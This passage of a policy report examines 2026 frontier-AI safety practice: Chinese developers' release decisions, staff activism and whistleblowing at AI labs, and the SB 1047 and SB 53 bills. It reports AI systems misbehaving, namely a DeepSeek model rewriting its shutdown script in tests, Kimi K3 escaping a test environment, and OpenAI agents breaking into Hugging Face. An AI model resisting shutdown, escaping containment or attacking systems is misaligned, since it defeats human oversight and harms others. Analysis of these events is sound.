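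| August | Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights; Tencent published the weights of a Hy4 preview | OpenAI announced a training pause |
| September | | Framework 3.0 |
| October | Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, with reduced cyber ability | China drafted export controls on AI hacking tools |
| November | Tencent released the full Hy4 and a system card; Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed; an outside assessment of a DeepSeek model appeared | China's economic planning agency promised new safety standards; plans for a broad AI law were public by the end of the month |
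| 3 December | DeepSeek published a policy on when it will release weights | |

Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, offers the best comparison over time because it released two versions of one model about ten weeks apart. It published the weights of the preview version on 28 August. Its announcement said that the model had helped to improve its own training methods, and presented this "early-stage recursive self-improvement loop" as an achievement, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI consider much the same ability a danger and test their models for it.

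Tencent released the full version more cautiously, on 4 November. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company restricted the model's cyber training to defensive work, such as finding and fixing flaws, and left out material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems. Tencent's own specialists found no sign of higher cyber risk and no meaningful help with harmful biology. This time the company left the weights and a safety report for later release. Within weeks it published an 81-page system card, which included tests of frontier risks by independent evaluators. According to Thorbecke, no major Chinese AI company had published such tests before.

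Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, also removed cyber-related data from the training of K3.1 Pro. This method suits open-weight models because every downloaded copy lacks the techniques left out of training, at least until someone trains it further. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's own cyber benchmark, against 90.5% for a similar version without the measures, so it failed twice as often.

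Nobody has independently verified those scores. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, so Moonshot slowed the growth of its models' hacking ability but didn't reverse it. The company says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That promise is easy to keep while its models are some way behind the frontier, as Kimi K3 was in July.

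Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3 and told organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before publicly releasing the model's weights in stages. This gives defenders time to prepare but doesn't make the model less capable.

Alibaba is the weakest example. It announced new guardrails for its flagship and kept the stronger version closed, but it had kept most of its top models closed since early 2025, long before anyone described this as a safety measure. A closed model is also easier to charge for.

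### DeepSeek's assessment and its policy on open weights

In November DeepSeek had an outside group assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) names the group as Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and reports that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them. The 40% rate is the relevant one for anyone running a downloaded copy, which doesn't include the provider's guardrails.

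About a week later, DeepSeek published its policy. The company will approve online services and downloadable weights separately, and will turn off the service's guardrails when it tests any model it is considering for open release. It compares each model with others on cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

| Level | How the model compares | What open release requires |
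|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Routine assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Analysis of red lines, risk reduction, tests without guardrails and explicit approval |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Analysis of red lines showing a documented margin of safety |

IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* reports that DeepSeek will consider releasing L2 models in stages. This looks much closer to a Western safety framework than anything the company had published before, because it connects test results to release decisions.

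The first two thresholds are weak because they depend on other developers' models. If a rival publishes a dangerous model, DeepSeek can publish a slightly weaker one after only a routine assessment, however much harm that model could do. A single release of this kind often adds little danger when a stronger model is already available, as DeepSeek could argue, but if every developer reasoned this way, one careless company could lower the standard for all of them. Anthropic's dependence on what its competitors do raises the same worry.

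It's also unclear whether the policy is in force. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reported on 4 December that the file had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, a day after it went up, and described the contents from copies that users had saved. DeepSeek may have wanted to correct something or had second thoughts.

### Which cause fits the dates

The new framework can't have started this trend, because Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights in August, before the framework appeared. Actualno calls DeepSeek's policy a direct result of changes that include version 3.0. But version 2.0 also warned about loss of control and open models, and the developers didn't respond like this in the year after it appeared. Version 3.0 may have added some pressure, but something else must have changed too.

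The draft export controls look like a better explanation for the cuts to cyber capabilities, since Moonshot announced its new model only about a week after the draft. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* presents the cuts as following the proposal. The draft would ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, and could restrict overseas use of language models that officials judge "world-leading".

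But Moonshot had removed the cyber data from its training material, and a week is almost certainly too short to do that, train a model of around three trillion parameters and compare it with an unfiltered version. Tencent had a few weeks at most. Unless officials told the companies what was coming, which is possible, the draft didn't cause the filtering. The draft could easily have affected how prominently the companies advertised the filtering.

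Foreign tests and incidents fit the early changes better. In July the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 alongside Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with exploits or attacks, and that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself. Kimi K3 also broke out of one of the British institute's test environments, according to Ding and Anderson. The OpenAI break-in became public that month. Z.ai and Moonshot, whose models the institutes had tested, then became the first two companies in the table to change a release. With only two companies, the timing could be a coincidence, but the changes did come after the tests and incidents, and at least Moonshot had enough time to respond to them.

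Tencent had its own incident in October, when agents it used to test other companies' models searched for information on Alibaba's map service. Tencent found no deliberate targeting and promised tighter controls. The incident came too late to explain most of Hy4's training, but it might help explain the outside tests.

As at OpenAI, it is hard to separate the effect of rising capability from that of the incidents. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models' cyber and then biological abilities would reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm". Chinese policy may respond to capability too. A Carnegie Endowment article (2025) on policy since DeepSeek's rise describes a cycle in which Beijing loosens control when it feels technologically weak and tightens it when it feels strong. A Chinese analyst whom 陈 quotes similarly attributes the focus on applications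 to extreme risks seeming remote while Chinese models were catching up. We would expect Chinese officials and companies to pay more attention to those risks as the gap narrows, and in 2026 both did.

Overseas sales help explain why foreign incidents would matter to a Shenzhen company such as Tencent, but they can't explain the timing alone, because Chinese companies were selling abroad before any of this. TechNode reports that Tencent offered the Hy4 preview in the international versions of its work and coding tools, and through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. A foreign business that has just read about runaway agents may want evidence of safety before it buys. Under the export draft, Tencent also has to persuade its own government that a model is harmless enough to sell abroad.

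A less reassuring interpretation of the draft is that it may be meant to keep strong hacking capabilities within China. Charles Li, an analyst at the cybersecurity organisation TeamT5, told Bloomberg that Beijing increasingly sees cyber capabilities as strategic assets. Moonshot did train a more capable version, since it published that version's score, but it hasn't said what it will do with it. If Chinese developers start offering stronger hacking models to domestic customers while exporting weaker ones, export policy will be a better explanation than safety.

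DeepSeek moved last, when all these causes were already present, so the timing of its move doesn't help much to tell them apart. In July its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that even the most powerful models would be open, according to АиФ's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?* (2026). By December that commitment was conditional. Between those dates, researchers at CrowdStrike had reported that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. State pressure to close models is a less obvious cause, because Xi had urged an audience in Shanghai to "encourage open-source" in July. However, The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) notes that he warned about AI's rapid advance in the same speech.

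The policy's wording is more informative, because it uses "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for severe risks from general-purpose models, and its four risk areas are nearly the same as those in the EU's Code of Practice. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) complained in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* that a March 2025 draft of the Code made only those four compulsory. DeepSeek's models are available in Europe, so it has a reason to prepare for questions from the AI Office. But the policy takes its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and there is no direct evidence that anyone at DeepSeek had European law in mind. European law plausibly influenced the policy's vocabulary, but it may not have influenced anything else.

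Pressure from staff is the hardest of the three explanations to support here, because Chinese employees haven't publicly called for any of these changes.

### Whether Western indices underrate Chinese practice

Foreign reviewers can't see some Chinese safety work. In September 2025, SCMP's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* reported, citing one unnamed source, that DeepSeek had run internal tests for frontier risks. When the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its winter edition two months later, it still had no published results to grade. Companies also deal with regulators through the filing system, which the public can't inspect.

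The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body linked to the state, also tests models. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* reports that in the last quarter of 2024 CAICT ran attacks on seven language models and nine that also handle images or other media, but didn't publicly match scores to companies. An index that grades named developers can't use these results. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that for 2026 CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results.

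Tencent's system card also fits this reading. A company that had never tested for severe risks would struggle to produce 81 pages, with outside evaluations, within weeks of a launch, so Tencent probably already had people and methods that it hadn't disclosed in earlier releases. The autumn changes all came too late for the institute's latest grades, which are therefore out of date for several Chinese companies.

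Chinese developers probably test more than they publish, but it's much less clear that they have tested for the right things or acted on the results. The filing system mostly covers content and data, so a company could pass without ever checking for biological risks. Outsiders could also directly measure Kimi K3's willingness to help with attacks and the DeepSeek model's interference with its shutdown script, without reading Chinese policy documents. If developers found these problems in private testing, they didn't fix them before release.

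The difficulty extends beyond the West. 陈, who is fairly sympathetic to the Chinese system, says its blind spot is that outsiders struggle to verify how well companies carry out the rules.

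## What employees can change, and where

Staff at a developer can see things that regulators and outside reviewers can't, such as whether the company ran a test before launch and what it did with the result. If they object, they can resign, push for a change as a group, refuse particular work, or tell an authority or the press what they know.

### What gives staff power over a developer

Resignations hurt a company most when it can't replace the people who leave. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, cites one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That number has grown, but few people can push the frontier forward, and the best of them received $5 million or more a year. *Researchers United?* accepts that these researchers' power is limited, because executives control the money for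 training runs, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and other people will take the jobs of those who resign.

Employees can resign more easily where competitors are free to hire them. California courts refuse to enforce most contracts that bar staff from joining a competitor. British courts enforce reasonable ones, and Chinese law allows them for up to two years. A foreign researcher in the United States may also have to leave the country after losing a job, and Abdalla notes that workers on visas face different risks from citizens when they protest.

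Employees are safer protesting in large numbers, because a company can easily replace two protesters but not 2,000. A recognised union adds a legal right to negotiate, at least over pay and conditions. Refusing work puts direct pressure on a developer that has to keep improving its models to stay competitive. Disclosure depends less on numbers, since one person with a document can be enough, but that person needs legal protection and somewhere to publish.

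### What technology workers have tried

To find out what actions technology workers take, Abdalla searched an archive of American newspapers for articles about staff at Google and Microsoft. The search returned 11,859 articles published up to March 2025. Two readers judged 154 of them relevant and extracted 153 separate actions. Of these, 33 were anonymous leaks, 33 were quiet internal protests such as petitions, and 25 were lawsuits.

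The most common cause was the workers' own conditions, such as pay and employment status (43 actions). Another 22 actions opposed war or supported Palestinians. Abdalla doesn't list the safety of AI models among the main causes, so his review is better evidence about how technology companies treat protest in general than about safety practice.

Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then fell, perhaps because company crackdowns frightened staff or because newspapers lost interest. Newspapers also miss many actions, since only about 40% of those reported overlapped with a separate database of collective action.

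Abdalla's two main examples of success are Project Maven and Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was developing for China. Google cancelled Dragonfly after staff protested and a senior scientist resigned over it. Abdalla thinks retaliation and new contract terms have made such successes rarer. That is plausible, but he counted actions without recording which ones achieved their aim, so his data can't show that the success rate fell.

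He also asked current and recent employees of the two companies, all of whom had taken part in activism, to compare 37 types of action. From each set of four actions, they picked those with the most and least impact, or the most and least risk. The correlation between perceived risk and perceived impact was 0.58 (1 would be a perfect correlation), so they tended to think that the actions most likely to work were also the most likely to get them into trouble. Resigning in public seemed to them much more effective than resigning quietly, and only a little riskier. However, only five people answered all the questions, and their answers about impact were opinions.

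### Project Maven and the 2026 Pentagon deal

Google staff almost certainly caused the company to give up its Pentagon work on Project Maven. Google had taken on the work willingly, the Pentagon hadn't withdrawn it, and its decision came about two months after the staff letter. After the protests, Google also published a commitment not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms.

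The protest had less effect on the military. Maven continued without Google, and the US has reportedly used it to choose targets in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. The effect on Google did not last. Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* reports that the company removed the commitment from its website in February 2025.

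In March 2026 nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*. The following month Google let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 employees signed a letter opposing this, but Google kept the deal.

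This is close to a before-and-after comparison, because the company, the customer and the tactic were all the same, but several other things had changed. About 3,000 people signed in 2018, roughly five times as many as in the later case. In 2024 Google fired 28 employees who had protested against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government (The National, *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026). The firings probably made others more cautious.

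Refusing the Pentagon had also become commercially riskier. When Anthropic did so, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told defence contractors to stop using its products, according to Mint. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted contracts similar to Google's, so staff who objected had fewer other AI companies to move to. Google's staff faced all of these changes at once, and any of them could have made the letter fail.

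### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered jobs to the company's roughly 770 employees, and by 20 November most of them had signed a letter threatening to move there unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Within five days Altman had returned and most of the board had left.

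Microsoft and other investors also wanted Altman back, so the board would have faced strong pressure even without the employees' letter. But the letter was probably decisive. The board had already resisted investors once by appointing a new interim chief executive, and it could have held out against them for a while, but it couldn't run a laboratory without researchers.

OpenAI's staff didn't make the company more careful when they forced the board to reverse its dismissal of the chief executive. The board belonged to a non-profit whose duty was to put the company's mission ahead of profit, and its power to remove a chief executive it no longer trusted was a check on the company. People still dispute how far the dismissal was about safety, but the episode shows that employees with power don't necessarily want more caution.

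Money may have been part of the reason employees signed the letter. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale at risk. Many employees were no doubt also loyal to him, and we can't tell from the letter which motive mattered more.

Employees who own shares in their company can have a financial reason to oppose caution or to support it, depending on how close rivals are. Suppose an engineer holds $2 million of shares in a company that is considering delaying a model to fix a flaw. The delay would cut the chance of a serious accident from 8% to 2%, and an accident would halve the share price, so the delay saves her an average of $60,000 (6% of the $1 million she would lose). If a rival is close and the delay lowers the share price by 10%, it also costs her $200,000, which gives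 her a reason to oppose it. With no close rival, the price might fall by only 1%, and she would have a reason to support the delay because it costs her just $20,000.

When staff can sell their shares also matters. An employee whose wealth is in shares of a private company has a strong reason to stay on good terms with it. After a stock-market listing and the usual waiting period, that employee can sell and then afford to resign or criticise the company. Anthropic's listing could make some of its staff more outspoken, though daily changes in the share price may make those who keep their shares more cautious.

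### The right to warn and the support for SB 1047

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement or give up nearly $2 million in shares. He refused to sign. According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, OpenAI backed down once the press reported the story.

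In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because they protect people who report lawbreaking, and the risks that worried the signatories weren't yet illegal.

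OpenAI had already released former employees from the non-disparagement clauses in May, so the June letter can't have caused that change. Kokotajlo's refusal and the press coverage probably did, since the company had little reason to give up the clauses before anyone outside knew about them. Google DeepMind employees signed the letter, but the company kept using a similar clause.

It may have had more influence on legislators. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect people who report substantial dangers to public safety or breaches of federal law. Grassley tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

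In September 2024 more than 100 current and former employees of leading developers publicly asked Governor Newsom to sign California's SB 1047, but he vetoed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta had continued to oppose the bill, and Anthropic had already given it cautious support, so there is no sign that the employees' statement changed any company's position. The signatories hadn't threatened to leave or stop working, and a company can ignore such a statement with few consequences.

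Staff had more success in 2026, when Greg Brockman dropped his second donation to Leading the Future after they objected. He could do that without changing a product or losing a customer.

### The DeepMind union

In the spring of 2026, employees at Google DeepMind's London office began the first serious attempt to unionise a frontier developer. They wanted Google to stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its AI and to restore its commitment on weapons. They also asked for an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds.

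Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) exaggerates how far staff had got towards unionising. The 98% vote in favour was among staff who already belonged to the Communication Workers Union, so it doesn't show what the other staff thought. Google correctly said at the time that there had been no vote to unionise.

Talks with management failed, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles disputes over union recognition. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a WIRED report, says the unions asked the committee to confirm that they had enough support to trigger a ballot. The company would have to respect the result. By 1 December, a vote among the London office's 1,200 employees was expected soon, according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026).

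Even if the union wins, Google may not have to discuss its military contracts. DeepMind's lawyers argue that staff can negotiate over matters such as holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts the company accepts. Semafor also notes that British law limits a union's influence to things like working conditions. A right to refuse certain work could perhaps count as a working condition, but a ban on selling to the Pentagon almost certainly couldn't.

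The union's informal power may matter more. One DeepMind employee told The National that staff might hold a "research strike", in which they would stop improving Gemini. Steinhorn reports that losing staff worries DeepMind's managers so much that the company hasn't had layoffs in years. Her sources are union supporters, who have a reason to make their position sound strong. So far, they have threatened more than they have done. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who helped to organise the union before she resigned in October, said "We should have gone on strike this year," according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

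Other companies' staff in Britain may find it easier to organise. Since 30 October unions have had a legal right to enter workplaces to recruit, and employers who keep refusing can be fined up to £500,000. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google let another union, Prospect, into its offices within days, and that Meta had already signed a similar agreement. Prospect wants a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI at work, but these demands don't cover how Google tests its models.

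### The gag clause at DeepMind

Liguori's resignation led to a clearer success. On 21 October she told the BBC that her contract barred her for life from criticising Google. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also resigned over military work, published the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024.

IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that dozens of staff then joined an internal discussion, and that on 30 October an executive told them Google wouldn't enforce the clause against people who left. On 3 November the company said it had removed the lifetime restriction for new recruits. It left existing contracts unchanged, but Steinhorn reports that it was later considering amending those too.

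Kirsch says that he raised the clause in a formal disclosure in September and that nothing happened. After the two former employees went public, Google acted within nine days. It may have begun to revise its contracts earlier, since its spokesperson said only that the change was "recent", but publicity seems at least to have sped up the change.

The clause was easy for Google to give up because it earned the company nothing and was embarrassing to defend in public. But Google hasn't changed its position on the union's main demand, which would cost it government contracts.

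### The calls to slow down in 2026

Military contracts are about who uses a model. In 2026, large numbers of staff also began to protest how fast companies were developing their models.

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from July 2026, asked for a collective slowdown. It had over 1,100 signatories at launch, from several competing developers including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. A collective request avoids a weakness of protests at a single company, whose managers can always reply that a rival would carry on.

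In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work permanently inside the laboratories, the top developers to coordinate their safety rules, and governments to cooperate internationally. The title suggests that he had the staff letter in mind, but he also had other reasons to write it. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents.

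Jacob Coxon publicly left Anthropic on 8 September, accusing it and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, said Coxon was "correct" and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10%. Amodei's essay appeared four days after Coxon's post. Coxon may have affected its timing, but the plan in the essay was so detailed that work on it probably began before he resigned.

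The political response was broader than after earlier warnings and included a few Republicans, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. But Coxon can't take credit for the two main measures the article mentions, because House members had proposed mandatory security audits in July and the legislature had already passed the bill on independent auditors that Newsom signed on 9 September.

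It is even harder to show that the letter changed what companies did. OpenAI's training pauses came after the letter, but they also came after security incidents, and the company cited those incidents and its own test results as reasons. OpenAI also paused alone, whereas the letter called for companies to slow down together. Staff may have made the decision easier for executives to defend, but an internal record of who argued for the pause would be better evidence than the dates.

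By November some staff wanted to go further. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on 24 November, cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some employees wanted to keep these models inside the company, and others wanted to stop training new ones. The sources said employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

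OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Neither company said staff had asked for these changes. The sources are anonymous, and some may work elsewhere, so we can't tell how many employees agree with them.

Keeping a model inside the company would also have benefits and drawbacks for safety. Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out that an internal model isn't automatically safe, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased. Without a release, the company would normally publish no system card, so outsiders could know less about the most dangerous models.

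### Whistleblower protection in four places

The law affects how much an employee risks by disclosing a problem. California, the EU, the UK and China protect different people and different kinds of report.

| Place | What the law protects | Main gap for AI staff |
|---|---|---|
| California | Under SB 53, reports of catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law by employees who work on serious safety risks | Contractors and most other employees |
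| European Union | Reports of breaches of EU law, including the AI Act, by current and former staff and contractors | Dangers that break no rule |
| United Kingdom | Disclosures in the public interest about crimes, breaches of legal duties or dangers to health and safety | Stricter conditions for going to the press |
| China | Official policy encourages insiders to report serious violations and hidden risks to the authorities | Little protection for going public |

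Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the law reduced the number of people who qualify for protection and weakened the safeguards critics had asked for. An engineer who maintains servers and happens to discover a faked safety test, for example, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

British law comes closest to covering what the "right to warn" signatories wanted, because it protects disclosures about dangers to health and safety even if nobody has broken a law. It also voids any contract term that tries to prevent a protected disclosure. DeepMind's lifetime clause was therefore partly unenforceable, but according to IBTimes UK, an employee told The Washington Post that it could still intimidate people.

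Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that few outsiders could establish which account is true, and that other employees will see the dismissal as a warning either way.

Legal protection doesn't seem to decide where people speak out. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement in 2024, before any American law specifically protected AI whistleblowers. Mistral's staff have the EU's broader protection, yet the best-known protests have all been at American-owned companies. A good reputation, savings and a rival company willing to hire them probably give researchers more confidence than a statute, and the press is more interested in OpenAI than in Mistral.

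### Why Chinese companies have had no public whistleblowers

Chinese employees have less protection of almost every kind. They can't legally form an independent union, and the state controls the domestic press. But these limits may not fully explain their silence.

In the Huxiu essay, 陈 asks why Chinese developers have had no equivalent of Coxon and attributes this mainly to how the country handles risk. Li Yong, an analyst quoted in the essay, says that in the United States the people who understand the risks best work inside private companies. Regulators therefore depend on whistleblowers, journalists, courts and Congress to find out what is happening. In China, officials turn each risk into a requirement that companies must meet through filings and technical standards, so the argument takes place out of public view.

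This explains why the debate is quieter, but it doesn't show that whistleblowers are unnecessary. The filing system doesn't require biological tests, so an employee who disclosed that a developer had skipped them would be at least as useful to the public in Hangzhou as in San Francisco.

Censorship is an obvious alternative explanation. In September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published an essay on how people might live alongside superhuman AI. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* shows that he broke off a passage about communism because he worried it wouldn't get past the censors.

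But Liu still wrote that AI development was a "cruel arms race" that would probably destroy his own career, and DeepSeek didn't ask him to take the essay down. People in China can also discuss AI risk publicly. The state-run Global Times reported the Anthropic researchers' warnings about human extinction, in an article translated in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026). *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) describes critics of AI in Chinese media, policy, academic and scientific circles, some of whom raised safety concerns.

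Some of Fu's critics also said China's own deployment of AI was poorly coordinated, but in none of these examples did an employee accuse their own company of carelessness. Liu mainly criticized Anthropic, and said he stayed at DeepSeek because it gives powerful AI to everyone. He may have chosen Anthropic because it was safe to criticize, or he may believe the greater danger is a few American companies controlling the technology. Many readers in Chinese technology forums agreed with him.

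Chinese founders have similar doubts about American warnings. Dagens PS's *Kina tiger om AI-riskerna trots oron från USA:s techbjässar* reports that one founder told CNBC the publicity around the warnings was "a little exaggerated", and that another thought it was no coincidence that they came once Chinese companies had built superior AI. If employees share this view, they have less reason to blow the whistle.

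Anonymous leaks would help to show whether Chinese staff stay quiet because they are afraid or because they agree with their employers. If they were worried but afraid to speak openly, we would expect some of them to contact foreign journalists anonymously. The one anonymous report mentioned earlier, about DeepSeek's private tests for frontier risks, made the company look more careful than its publications did. That is slight evidence that staff agree, though leaking to a foreign newspaper could be so dangerous in China that even very worried employees wouldn't try it.

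### Whether careful companies simply hire people who protest

Anthropic has some of the strongest safety practices and some of the most outspoken staff. The activism may be partly a result of the company's approach to safety, because a company that presents itself as careful will attract people who worry about AI, and those people are more likely to protest. So Anthropic's staff are not necessarily the reason it is careful.

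The dates support this objection. Anthropic's first safety policy came three years before Coxon and Hubinger publicly criticised the company. Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI over safety, chose both the policy and the first employees. The founders' beliefs could therefore explain why the policy and the activism appeared at the same company.

Recruiting people this way can still restrain a company later. Someone who could earn as much elsewhere may join because of a promise about safety, and may leave if the company breaks it. A DeepMind employee told The National that many colleagues had joined to benefit humanity and felt "betrayed" by the military work. Even a cynical executive has to consider the effect of losing them. Hubinger was still in his job in November, two months after publicly agreeing with one of Anthropic's harshest critics. Anthropic may tolerate dissent on principle,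 or it may need him too much to punish him.

Recruiting on safety seems to give staff some influence, but not enough to stop a change that executives think the company needs to compete. The best evidence comes from companies that dropped or weakened the promises that had attracted their staff. Google dropped its commitment on weapons in 2025 and kept its Pentagon deal despite the protests. Anthropic weakened its pause pledge in February 2026, the same month that one of its safety researchers, Mrinank Sharma, resigned with a warning that the world was in peril. Both companies made these decisions even though many of their employees cared about the issue.

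Resignations also move that influence from one company to another. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when an organisation gets worse, the people who care most about quality may leave first, taking the strongest complaints with them. Suppose two developers each have 100 researchers, 30 of whom would protest over safety. If 20 of those 30 move from the first company to the second, the first has 10 potential protesters among 80 researchers and the second has 50 among 120. The total is still 60, but the second company faces far more pressure than the first.

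Something like this probably widened the gap between American developers when OpenAI's most safety-minded staff left to found Anthropic. It should matter less for differences between countries, because a researcher can move between two companies in San Francisco much more easily than from Hangzhou to San Francisco.

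## Why some frontier AI bills passed and others failed

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, although staff at leading developers had urged him to sign it. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener. Because the state, sponsor and governor were the same, comparing the two bills comes closer to Mill's method of difference than most comparisons in AI law do, which makes it a good test of how companies influence legislation.

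### Lobbying, structural power and quiet politics

Companies gain lobbying power by meeting officials, paying for campaigns and organising trade groups. The economist George Stigler explained in 1971 why they are often better at this than the public. As *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) summarises his argument, firms with concentrated stakes have stronger reasons to influence a rule than consumers, whose interests are diffuse. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $100 million each and be worth $20 to each of 40 million Californians. The rule would be worth having, because its benefits would total $800 million and its costs $500 million. But each company would have a good reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly anyone would spend an afternoon campaigning for a rule worth $20 to them.

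Structural power is the influence a company has without lobbying, because officials fear losing its investment, jobs or technology. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that this fear may lead officials to go easy on a company. Hacker and Pierson think companies have more structural power over American states than over the federal government, because they can leave a state more easily than the country. This power is hard to measure, since its main effect may be to deter legislators from proposing bills.

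The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that business influence also depends on public attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, because few voters cared about the subject and politicians deferred to people who seemed to understand it. Business lost much of this advantage on subjects that voters did follow, such as executive pay.

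### What changed between SB 1047 and SB 53

The legislature passed both SB 1047 and SB 53, so the governor decided their different outcomes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from July, compares the two bills and lists the committee's amendments. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) describes the version that legislators voted on in September. Together with CSIS's comparison, these documents show how the text changed.

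| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, July 2025 draft as amended | SB 53, signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to turn off models it controls | Developer must disclose whether it can | No duty to be able to |
| Outside audit | Required | Yearly, from 2030 | Optional |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of catastrophe is unreasonable | Developer must explain a decision to release | No ban on release |
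| Companies with the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost at least $100 million to train, and some others | Developers above 10^26 operations with revenue over $100 million | Developers above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if a threat is imminent | 15 days, or 24 hours if a threat is imminent |
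| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None | None |

SB 1047 would also have put duties on companies that rent out computing power. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that the state attorney general could have held developers liable if models they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 instead penalises a developer that fails to publish the required documents, makes false statements in them or doesn't follow its own framework.

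SB 53 became stricter and then milder within a few months. The Senate passed it 37–0 in May 2025, when it dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener added the safety duties in July. A committee then added audits, which would start in 2030 so that an industry of AI auditors had time to grow, but the audits were removed by September. In place of audits, the final law only requires a developer to report how far outside evaluators were involved, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. The final bill passed the Assembly 59–7 and the Senate 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

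The political setting had changed as well:

- After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and Wiener based SB 53 on it.
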